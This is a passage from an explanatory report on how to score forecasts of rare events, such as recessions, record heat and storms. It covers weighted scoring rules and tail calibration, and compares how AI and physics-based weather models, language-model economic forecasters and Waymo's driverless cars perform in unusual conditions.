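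Some forecasters may also have made extreme predictions because of incentives such as publicity, rather than overreaction. Mitchell and Pearce (2004) had such incentives in mind when they studied the same newspaper's panel in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*. Either cause has the same effect for a reader who sees only the published forecasts.

The economist Nouriel Roubini is the best-known person to have "called" the 2008 crash. According to Fortune (2025), he earned the nickname "Dr. Doom" in the mid-2000s by warning of a housing crash that Wall Street dismissed, and has regularly raised alarms since. The journalist Joe Keohane, quoted in Institutional Economics' *Roubini*, listed several of his predictions that failed soon afterwards. In October 2008 Roubini said the government would have to close the markets for a week or two, which didn't happen. In January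 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. That March he predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 during the year, but it never did.

These failures fit Denrell and Fang's argument, but they don't show that Roubini's overall record is poor. Keohane chose these forecasts because they were wrong, which is as unfair as choosing the housing crash forecast because it was right. All three also followed from the same belief that the crisis would get even worse, so they are closer to one mistake than to three.

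Roubini's housing warning deserves more credit than a bare prediction of a crash would, because he named the part of the economy that later failed, and that is harder to get right by luck. A fair test would score together all of his dated predictions from before and after 2008, including the disasters he predicted that never came.

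## Which scores give rare events more weight and stay fair?

Evaluators can give recessions extra weight without grading forecasters only on recession years. For every year, they can score the probability a forecaster gave to a fall in output, whether or not output fell, and give that score more weight than scores on questions about ordinary growth.

### The continuous ranked probability score

This method needs forecasts that give a probability for every range of outcomes. Let F(z) be the probability that a forecaster gives to growth of z or less, and let y be the growth that actually happens. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is:

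CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if growth turns out to be z or lower, and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared gap is the Brier score for the question "will growth be z or lower?" The integral adds up these scores over all values of z, so lower is again better. If a forecaster names a single number with complete certainty, the total is the size of the miss, so a forecast of 2% growth scores 3 if output falls by 1%.

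The threshold-weighted CRPS adds a weight w(z), which can be zero but not negative:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

An evaluator can focus the score on recessions by setting w to 1 for values of z up to zero and to 0 for higher values. The score then assesses only predictions of whether output will shrink and by how much. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) calls this the most widely used threshold-weighted score.

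The weighted score is still proper because an honest probability gives the best expected Brier score on each question, and making some questions count for more doesn't change that.

Multiplying a year's whole score by a weight that depends on the outcome changes which forecast scores best. Lerch and colleagues explain that forecasters then do best by multiplying their honest probabilities by the weights and rescaling them to add up to 100%. If the chance of a recession is 10% and recession years count ten times, the best forecast is 10 × 0.1 / (10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9), or 53%. In the extreme case, grading only recession years makes 100% the best forecast, which creates the forecaster's dilemma.

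### Three forecasters and one recession

Suppose that over ten years output shrinks once, grows by 0 to 2% once, by 2% to 4% seven times, and by more than 4% once. Three forecasters each give probabilities that don't change from year to year.

| Forecaster | Below 0 | 0 to 2% | 2% to 4% | Above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1% | 14% | 75% | 10% |
| Realistic lower tail | 10% | 25% | 45% | 20% |
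| Alarmist | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

With four bands, the integral becomes a sum of Brier scores at the three boundaries between them. At the recession boundary, the narrow forecaster scores (0.01 − 1)² = 0.98 in the recession year and 0.0001 in each of the other years, for an average of 0.098.

| Average over ten years | Narrow | Realistic | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0 (recession) | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.340 |
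| Boundary at 2% | 0.163 | 0.183 | 0.520 |
| Boundary at 4% | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| Sum of the three, equal weights | 0.351 | 0.373 | 0.953 |
| Same sum, recession year counted ten times | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.13 |

With equal weights, the narrow forecaster ranks first because its forecasts of ordinary growth are better. If all the weight is on the recession boundary, the realistic forecaster ranks first and the alarmist is still last. The improper method, shown in the bottom row, ranks the alarmist first.

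Evaluators can keep all three boundaries and give the recession boundary more weight. The realistic forecaster ranks first once that boundary counts about 3.7 times as much as each of the others. The mathematics doesn't determine whether 3.7 is too much, so someone has to choose the weight, and a person who chooses it after seeing the results can often choose the winner.

The realistic forecaster's lead at the recession boundary is small, even though it gave the recession ten times as much probability as the narrow forecaster did. This lead also depends entirely on the one recession. Over the other nine years, the narrow forecaster averages 0.0001 at that boundary and the realistic one averages 0.01, so the narrow forecaster would win on the weighted score too.

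The weighted score corrects the rankings in the cases that Lerch and colleagues used to illustrate the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, the extremist forecast had looked best on the highest 5% of outcomes. When they scored every outcome and put the weight on thresholds in that range, the perfect forecast averaged 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. But the forecast that used no current information scored 0.019, so the weighted score barely separated it from the perfect one.

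They found the same with real forecasts of American growth four quarters ahead. The flexible autoregression scored 11% worse than the ordinary one on low-growth quarters alone, but 9% better on the threshold-weighted CRPS, close to its lead across all quarters.

### Scores based on logarithms

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the probability density) that a forecaster gave to what happened. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so it penalizes forecasters who nearly ruled out what happened much more heavily than the Brier score does.

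Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, adapted it to a chosen region such as the lower tail. Let f be the forecast's density and P the total probability it gives to the tail. Their censored likelihood score is:

- −log f(y) if the outcome is in the tail
- −log(1 − P) if it isn't

"Censored" means that the score treats all outcomes outside the tail as the same. A forecaster still has to get the total probability of the tail right, because the second line applies in every ordinary year. Older scores that only weighted the likelihood lacked this check, and Diks and colleagues point out that they favoured forecasts that put more probability in the chosen region.

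They also proposed a conditional likelihood score, which measures only the shape of the forecast within the tail. The score leaves out the total probability the forecaster gave to the tail, so on its own it can't show that someone has underestimated the risk of a recession.

In the ten-year example, the tail is a single band, so the censored likelihood score becomes an ordinary logarithmic score for the recession question. The realistic forecaster averages 0.33, the narrow one 0.47 and the alarmist 0.88. The ranking matches the earlier one at the recession boundary, but the narrow forecaster is now 44% worse than the realistic one, compared with 9% under the Brier score. If the narrow forecaster had said 0%, its score would have been infinite. This harsh penalty suits a user who mainly fears forecasters ruling out disasters, but it also lets one bad year decide the whole ranking.

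### Quantiles and growth-at-risk

Another approach is to ask forecasters for a bad-case number, such as the 5% quantile, which is the value that growth should fall below only 5% of the time. Economists call a low quantile of future growth "growth-at-risk", after a measure that banks use for possible losses.

The best-known study is by Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019). Their main finding, as summarised in Isler's *Words Matter* (2025), is that when financial conditions tighten, the low end of the range of possible American growth falls a lot, even if the middle falls only slightly. The IMF has adopted the approach to monitor risks.

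The score for a stated 5% quantile q is:

- 0.95 × (q − y) if growth y is below q
- 0.05 × (y − q) if growth is above q

If a forecaster gives −1% as the 5% quantile and output falls by 3%, the score is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. If output grows by 2.5%, the score is 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.175. The penalty for each point below the quantile is 19 times the penalty for each point above it, but growth should be above it 19 times as often as below. These effects balance at the true 5% quantile, so forecasters do best by reporting the quantile they believe is right.

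Even with a fair score, forecasters still need good predictors. Isler cites research that found several popular indexes of financial conditions did little to improve growth forecasts, except around the crisis they were designed to track. Isler's alternative, which measures the tone of American companies' reports to regulators, predicted downturns better than a standard index of financial conditions. But there are so few recessions to learn from that a new indicator like this deserves the same caution as the variables economists added to the yield curve.

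### Scores based on a user's costs

A user who knows what misses and false alarms cost can build a score directly from those costs. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) describes how to find the best decision for someone who believes the forecast, then score the forecast by the profit that decision earns. Such a score is proper because nobody can expect to earn more by acting on probabilities they don't believe.

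Suppose a miss causes a loss of 20, a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a correct call causes no loss. Taking precautions then makes sense whenever the chance of a recession is above 1/21, or about 5%. Over the ten years in the example, a user who trusts the narrow forecaster never takes precautions and loses 20 from the miss. Users who trust the realistic forecaster or the alarmist take precautions every year, and each loses 9 from the false alarms.

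If a miss causes a loss of only 5, precautions make sense when the chance of the event is above 1/6, or about 17%. Followers of the narrow and realistic forecasters then take no precautions and lose 5, while the alarmist's followers still lose 9.

So the realistic forecaster ties with the alarmist for one user and with the narrow forecaster for another. This kind of score measures how much a forecast was worth to a particular user. It's a poor general measure of quality because it depends only on which side of that user's threshold the probability falls.

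In *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions*, Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2023) propose a score that evaluates the whole forecast distribution but treats errors in the two directions differently. One version puts extra weight on the tails.

Evaluators can also penalize false alarms and misses unequally without meaning to. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines a threshold-weighted squared error for forecasts that are single numbers. If the threshold is zero growth, a forecast of 1% growth scores 1 when output falls by 1%, while a forecast of a 1% fall scores 3 when output grows by 1%. A false alarm thus gets three times the penalty of a miss of the same size, which could make forecasters cautious about predicting a fall.

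Honest forecasts are still optimal under this score, but other forecasts can be too. A forecaster who expects 2.25% growth gets the same expected score for reporting any number above zero. The score can still be useful. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* reports that it showed meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did.

### Calibrated overall but unreliable in the tail

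Scores rank forecasters, but a user may also want to know whether to trust a forecast's tail probabilities, and an ordinary calibration check can't show that. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who is too high half the time and too low the other half. The errors cancel over all outcomes, so the forecasts look calibrated, but they don't cancel in the tail.

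Their alternative, tail calibration, has two parts. The first is occurrence, or how often the outcome crosses a chosen threshold. Evaluators divide the number of crossings by the number the forecasts implied, which is the sum of their probabilities of a crossing. If the forecasts implied 10 recessions and 20 happened, the ratio is 2, and the forecasts gave recessions half the probability they should have.

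The second part is severity, or how far past the threshold the outcome goes. If the forecasts imply that output will fall by less than 1% in half of all recessions, it should do so in about half of the actual ones. Evaluators repeat this check for all other fractions, using only the cases in which the outcome crossed the threshold.

Both parts are necessary. A forecaster could describe the severity of recessions perfectly while giving them a tenth of their true probability. A forecaster could also predict the right number of storms over a year but badly underestimate their severity by expecting them on the wrong days. The real storms would then come on days when the forecast allowed for only slightly unusual winds.

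Allen and colleagues tested four sets of one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, with 81,548 forecasts in each set. One set came straight from a weather model's 51 simulations, and another was a smoothed version of these. For the other two, they corrected the model's output statistically, using a logistic distribution for one and a generalised extreme value distribution, which statisticians designed for extremes, for the other.

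Both corrected forecasts were well calibrated overall. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, so anyone using the standard checks would have chosen it. But its tail was much too thin, and it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. The extreme value version was reasonably reliable in both respects.

In formal tests at 10 and 15 millimetres of rain, every method except the extreme value version clearly failed on both occurrence and severity. Those tests treat all forecasts as independent, but one storm can soak many stations at once. Only about 400 of the 81,548 cases were above 15 millimetres, and the number of separate storms was presumably much smaller. The failures were large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion, but a closer result would be hard to trust.

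Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration doesn't require discrimination, so a forecaster who gives the same long-run distribution every day can pass. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping cases by information available beforehand and checking each group separately. This would expose a forecaster who ignored that information.

### Training models for the tail

Developers can also include tail performance in the target they train a model to optimise. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues tried this with three-day wind speed forecasts at 124 British weather stations. They counted wind above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5% of cases, as extreme.

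They started with models trained only to minimise the CRPS, then added either a direct penalty for poor tail calibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS to the training objective. The table shows how each addition changed the models' errors on later data, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
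| Simple statistical model | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| Generative neural network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

The 187% is large because the simple model was so well calibrated overall to begin with. In absolute terms, the improvement in the tail was larger than the overall worsening. The weighted CRPS seems the better choice here, since it cut tail miscalibration by nearly half in all three models and did little harm elsewhere. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two terms are on different scales and the same setting may affect a model more with one than with the other.

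Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising errors in severity alone. The models improved on severity, but every other measure got much worse. They compare this to the forecaster's dilemma, because severity counts only the cases in which an extreme event happened.

Before adding either term, they trained the first type of neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but in the tail some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly wrong. A developer who picked one by its average score would have chosen its tail behaviour more or less at random. Both added terms greatly reduced this variation.

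### Models as risky investments

The scores discussed so far average performance over time. Goulet Coulombe's 2026 paper, *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, proposes a Sharpe ratio that also reflects how much a model's gains over a benchmark vary over time, but the ratio can't distinguish a model that fails in recessions from one that does especially well in them.

Suppose one model gains 2 in each of nine ordinary years and loses 8 in one recession year, while another gains nothing in the ordinary years and 10 in the recession. Both average a return of 1 and have a Sharpe ratio of 0.32.

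The proposal's other measures do distinguish the two models. The Sortino ratio divides the average return by a measure of losses alone. It is 0.40 for the first model and has no upper limit for the second, because the second never loses to the benchmark. Maximum drawdown, the largest cumulative loss from a previous high, is 8 for the first and zero for the second.

In forecasts of US growth one quarter ahead from 2007 to 2019, neural networks had a larger average gain over the benchmark than the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The survey had a higher Sortino ratio (1.80 against 1.09) because it rarely did much worse than the benchmark. Kernel ridge regression had the largest average gain and the highest Sortino ratio, 2.85.

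Those ratios were a poor guide to later performance, since both kernel ridge regression and the survey did worse than the autoregression on the same task after the pandemic.

The choice of benchmark also matters. Goulet Coulombe concludes that the professionals are hard to beat because they rarely fail badly, but "badly" here means much worse than a simple autoregression. If both miss a recession by the same amount, the return is zero and no loss appears. He also proposes an "Edge Ratio", which compares each model with the best-performing rival in that quarter and so would reveal a shared failure only if at least one rival avoided it.

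### Too few events

Putting more weight on the tail doesn't add evidence about it. Lerch and colleagues simulated samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail and compared two forecasts that both had too light a tail, one lighter than the other. As they moved the threshold further into the tail, statistical tests based on the weighted scores stopped detecting the better forecast. Tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score increasingly favoured the worse one.

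This happens for the same reason that the narrow forecaster wins when the recession is left out of the ten-year example. If no outcome falls beyond the threshold, these scores depend only on how much probability each forecast put there, and the forecast that put the least there scores best. In a calm period, a tail-weighted score can therefore favor complacent forecasts even more than an ordinary score does, because it leaves out how accurate the forecasts were otherwise.

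An unweighted score may be better than a weighted one at detecting which of two forecasts is right. When one of them is the true distribution, a theorem by Neyman and Pearson implies that a test based on the unweighted logarithmic score is close to the most powerful possible. This test uses the whole sample, and a forecast with the wrong tail is often wrong elsewhere too. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighting adds little statistical power, so the reason to weight is that the user cares more about the tail.

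### What no proper score can detect

More data wouldn't remove every problem. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) that a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. This holds for every proper score, weighted or not, as long as the possible forecasts include one with a heavier tail than the true distribution.

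Their proof mixes a small share of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. As that share shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible, but the heavy-tailed part still supplies most of the probability of sufficiently extreme outcomes. Suppose the true distribution is a bell curve, so the chance of an outcome six or more standard deviations below average is about one in a billion. A forecaster mixes in a 0.1% share of a heavy-tailed distribution that gives such an outcome a 1% chance. The forecast probability is now about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the true figure, but the expected Brier score at that threshold worsens by only about 0.0000000001.

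The difference would be just as small if the truth included the wilder distribution and the forecaster left it out, which is the more dangerous mistake. Allen and colleagues show that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of AI models that forecast from tables of data, also warns that forecasts with nearly equal scores can have different tails.

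The theorem is about the far end of a distribution, such as the worst possible outcome or how fast probabilities shrink as outcomes get more extreme. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need measures that are less extreme. A quantile such as growth-at-risk has its own proper score. Expected shortfall, the average outcome beyond a quantile, has no proper score of its own, but evaluators can score it jointly with the quantile.

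Even these measures need more bad outcomes than most economic records contain. Twenty years of quarterly forecasts should include about four quarters below the 5% quantile, and all four could come from one recession.

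## Do AI systems with good averages hold up in rare conditions?

Weather data contain far more extreme events than economic data. One year of global forecasts includes more than 100,000 cases in which a location broke its temperature record, so weather is the best place to check whether AI systems with excellent averages also do well in rare conditions. Two research teams checked this in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

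### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people built or tested a system and those in which they use it. Let x stand for what the system observes and y for the outcome it has to predict. The chance of meeting a particular case is:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often those observations come up, and P(y | x) is the chance of the outcome given the observations.

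In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. A bank's loan model might suddenly see many more applicants without savings, though these applicants are no more likely to default than before. In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Applicants without savings become more likely to default, perhaps because local employers are closing, so what the model learned about them is now wrong.

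Label shift is a change in the base rate of an outcome, while cases of each kind look the same as before. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of events and also goes off in 10% of cases without an event. With a base rate of 2%, 14% of its alarms are right. If the base rate rises to 20%, 67% are right, although the alarm works as it did before. A shift can therefore make a system look better as well as worse.

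Rare events don't always involve a shift from the training data. Recessions are rare, but if a new one resembles earlier ones, a model may have learned from several like it. An event more extreme than anything in the training data is a harder test because the model has to extrapolate.

### Record-breaking weather

Traditional, physics-based weather models start from current conditions and use equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate what will happen next. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

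A record here is a value more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. The AI models were trained mainly on those years. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately. Heat records made up about one in 1,100 cases on land, so even large errors on them would barely change a model's average.

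Across all cases, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except that Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. On records of all three types, HRES did better at almost every forecast range, especially a few days ahead or less. The results for 2018 were similar. HRES also beat one version of GraphCast on records, even though developers had tuned that version on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year.

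The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. The errors grew with the margin by which a day broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES showed this pattern much less. The AI models also tended to miss the same records, so consulting several of them would protect a user less than if their errors were unrelated.

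Selecting cases because a record occurred could create the forecaster's dilemma, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again did better, although this sample was much smaller. It also did better on a measure that counts both false alarms and misses.

### An average compared with a single run

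Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. Developers trained these AI models to minimise squared error, so each one forecasts an average of the possible outcomes, like the economist who sees a 15% risk of recession and reports growth of 2.25%. HRES calculates one way the weather could develop, which may include an extreme.

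A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Measure temperatures in standard deviations from normal, and suppose that a physical model's forecasts vary as much as real temperatures and have a correlation of 0.8 with them. A second forecaster multiplies each of those forecasts by 0.8, which moves it closer to normal and gives the smallest possible average squared error. If temperatures and forecasts follow bell curves, the squared errors are:

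| Forecast | All days | Days three standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Same forecast, moved towards normal | 0.36 | 1.40 |

The two forecasts contain the same information, since anyone can convert one into the other. Yet the second is better on average and nearly twice as bad on very hot days, and it falls further short the hotter the day is. The AI models could therefore show much of the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found, including something like the soft cap, even if their forecasts contained as much information about coming heatwaves as those from HRES.

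*Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* made a fairer comparison by testing GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the average of many physics-based forecasts for storms that hit Britain in February 2020. Both kinds of model tended to understate the storms, particularly more than five to seven days ahead. The AI models predicted surface winds as well as or better than the physics-based average.

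But the example doesn't prove that AI models forecast extremes as well as physics-based models do. To test that, Wessel and colleagues used ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same moment whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is. They compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, using temperatures over land in 2022. They also included a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, because weather services usually correct raw forecasts before using them.

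They fixed the thresholds for extreme heat from past data and scored every case with the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS. This avoids the forecaster's dilemma. The table's first two columns cover forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records | Actual records for each one forecast | Share of records hotter than every member |
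|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Physics-based, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |

The last column shows how often a record was hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. This happened for about two in five records with the raw physics-based ensemble, and at most about one in five with the AI ensembles.

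But that column is also the weakest evidence, because it counts only cases in which a record occurred and so favours exaggerated forecasts. The corrected physics-based ensemble probably benefited from this, as its probabilities implied about 39% more records than occurred. The AI ensembles' results are more convincing because they predicted close to the right number of records and had the best Brier scores.

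The results depend partly on which temperatures the forecasts are scored against. Scientists reconstruct past weather by combining measurements with a model, and the reconstructions disagree about extremes. The one used for the main results contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022. Another, ERA5, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases were in both. When scored against ERA5, the raw physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, while the AI ensembles did better at three and a half days, when most of the world's land was in daylight.

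AI models also seem to learn the quirks of the data they train on. An older AI model trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble in 2020 when scored against ERA5, but came last when scored against the other reconstruction.

The AI ensembles also beat the raw physics-based ensemble when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with Brier scores for records 7% to 19% better. However, 50% to 52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one. A forecast for a whole grid cell will often miss a very local extreme, so the 9% to 21% in the main results is less reassuring for someone responsible for one town.

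Wessel and colleagues make a good case that AI models were better than the physics-based ensemble at predicting record heat in 2022. But they tested mainly one year and only temperature, which varies more smoothly than rain or wind. Zhang and colleagues also found problems with cold and wind records, which the Wessel study didn't cover. They expect probabilistic AI models to have trouble going beyond their training data too, because these models learn from the same past weather. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule this out.

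### Storms stronger than the training data

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. Rainfall around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours. Two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, although the highest such figure for that area in their training data was 33. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) investigates how they did it.

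The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have learned from similar storms elsewhere that were at least as strong, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. To find out, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 millimetres. They left the Dubai data unchanged. If the model had been extrapolating from local storms, its forecast should have stayed about the same, but it dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres.

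The altered model could no longer predict the flood, though it still predicted the storm's winds and pressure pattern correctly. Its global accuracy on 72 dates in 2024 barely changed, so someone who checked only the global scores would not have noticed the failure.

That experiment tested one model on one storm, but an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers supports its result. They trained another AI model, FourCastNet, on data without any category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, and it couldn't forecast category 5 storms, the strongest. When they removed those cyclones from the training data for only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the model could still forecast category 5 storms in that ocean. This suggests that AI weather models can forecast an event that is new to one region if they have trained on similar events elsewhere, but may fail on an event stronger than any of its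 kind in their training data.

GraphCast also underpredicted rare storms when its training data included stronger ones. Sun and colleagues looked at the five heaviest Dubai-type rainstorms in the Northern Hemisphere from 2020 to 2023. Each produced more than 90 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at between 30 and 60. Its training data included similar storms with up to 126 millimetres.

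Part of this failure probably comes from smoothing. If a model predicts a heavy downpour slightly too far east, squared error penalises it both for the rain it put in the wrong place and for the rain it missed. The model can reduce the penalty by predicting less rain over a wider area. FuXi, for example, forecast about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 the day before. The training data contained the same examples of heavy rain in both cases, so a lack of examples can't explain the whole shortfall.

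AI models have a mixed record on tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the model behind WeatherNext 2 on storms from 2025. The comparison included only the 41 of 53 storms that every model had forecast often enough. For about 90% of those 41, the model gave a higher probability to the storm's actual location than the physics-based ensemble did. Because of how the storms were selected, this result is weak evidence about storms that the models failed to foresee at all.

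The same AI model and an older AI ensemble usually understated the storms' strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble was closer. Chalumeau and colleagues also show why a general score wouldn't have revealed this. In storms from 2021 to 2023, the AI model with the better overall score around cyclones had the larger error in peak winds at shorter forecast ranges. The location forecast matters most for deciding where to evacuate, but the wind forecast matters more for judging whether a roof will hold.

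Developers may be able to keep AI models from understating strong winds by training them directly on wind data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. It has made live forecasts since June 2025 and predicts storm intensity better than specialised regional models. Its success is good evidence that AI models don't have to understate strong winds, but it doesn't show that they can predict a cyclone stronger than any in the database.

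### Monthly reversals and recessions

Tests of AI in economics include far fewer extreme events. In the live test by Zhao and colleagues, language models estimated economic indicators shortly before their release. The main score gives more weight to indicators that usually move share prices more, and the professional consensus scores zero. GPT-5 came first among the language models with 0.004, effectively a tie with the consensus.

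All four language models did badly when a monthly figure changed direction or jumped sharply. The table shows the three clearest cases, with each model's last estimate before the figure's release.

| Release (2026) | Actual change | Consensus | Range of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods orders, February | −1.4% | −1.2% | −0.50% to +0.89% |
| Industrial production, March | −0.5% | +0.1% | +0.15% to +0.30% |
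| Retail sales, March | +1.7% | +1.4% | +0.40% to +0.60% |

The models stayed too close to the recent trend, and in each case they all missed in the same direction, so averaging their answers would have helped very little.

Zhao and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, so some large errors were inevitable. But the professional consensus forecast was closer than every model's on all three surprises, although it also wrongly predicted growth in industrial production. Each case was a single monthly figure from a period without a recession. The cases are a reason to watch for slow reactions at a real turning point, but weak evidence of how the models would perform at one.

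The four models reacted differently to an inflation shock. Annual consumer price inflation reached 3.3% in March 2026 because energy prices jumped. In the week before the release, GPT-5's estimates varied widely and were mostly far too low, but it then raised them and finished at 3.3%. Qwen3-80B, the smallest of the four, gave the steadiest estimates and finished at 2.7%. Its estimates were steady because it failed to update them, which could have been mistaken for confidence.

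A later version of the test raises a similar concern about caution. Over about a month in the summer of 2026, a team of AI agents that checked one another's work scored 0.020, while the same underlying model working alone scored −0.080. On average, the team's estimates were less than half as far from the consensus as the actual figures were. Staying close to the consensus helps in an ordinary month but could make a system late to notice a major change.

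A different kind of AI model showed the opposite pattern. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) built a small forecasting model and trained it first on about ten million artificial data series, many with sudden jumps, changes of trend or shifts between calm and volatile periods. They then trained it on artificial data resembling the American economy, using only figures that forecasters would have had at the time.

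They tested the model on 123 American indicators from 1999 to 2024. When it forecast one month ahead, its typical error was about 3% lower than that of a simple autoregression, and its error for employment was 25% lower. The gains for employment, unemployment and interest rates were largest around the recessions of 2001 and, especially, 2008–09. In the calm expansions between recessions, the autoregression was hard to beat. The model's modest average gain therefore understates how well it did at turning points, much as the average did for the factor model that Siliverstovs and Wochner tested.

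The evidence covers only two recessions and compares the model with a very simple method that does badly when conditions change. Carriero and colleagues also left out all forecasts for January to June 2020, which is understandable because the errors from a few months of the pandemic could have outweighed those from the other 25 years. But this removes the most abrupt turning point in the period, so the results can't show how the model handles such a shock. The model also forecast interest rates less accurately than the autoregression in 2022 and 2023, when the Federal Reserve raised rates steadily and a forecast that followed their recent path did well.

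Carriero and colleagues mention another study in which a much larger AI model, Chronos-2, also had its biggest advantage during crises. That result is harder to interpret because the model's training data may have included what happened in those crises.

### Fewer crashes and a freeway ban

Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). But on 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

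The crash record is strong evidence about injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 208 reported injuries over 270 million miles, so an 82% reduction is far too large to be luck. The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers would cause only about three over that distance.

The record also says very little about construction closures. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a closure, and that Waymo's cars are 50 times as dangerous as human drivers there. If they are 82% safer everywhere else, their overall injury rate compared with human drivers is:

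0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 50 = 0.185

The cars would still be 81.5% safer overall, so the average would hide the problem, as it did for System A. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that the real cars are that dangerous in closures.

A count of injury crashes also leaves out near misses, such as a car that drives into a road closure and happens not to hit anyone. Regulators can treat such an incident as a warning without waiting for an injury. They also have more reason to worry about a repeated mistake by driverless cars than by people, because many cars running the same software may all make it or get stuck at once, as many did during San Francisco's December 2025 blackout.

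California's decision was therefore consistent with the good crash record. The state barred the cars from the type of road where the problem had appeared, and they kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A complete ban would have been harder to defend, since having human drivers give those rides would probably have led to more injuries.

### Sepsis alerts in 2020

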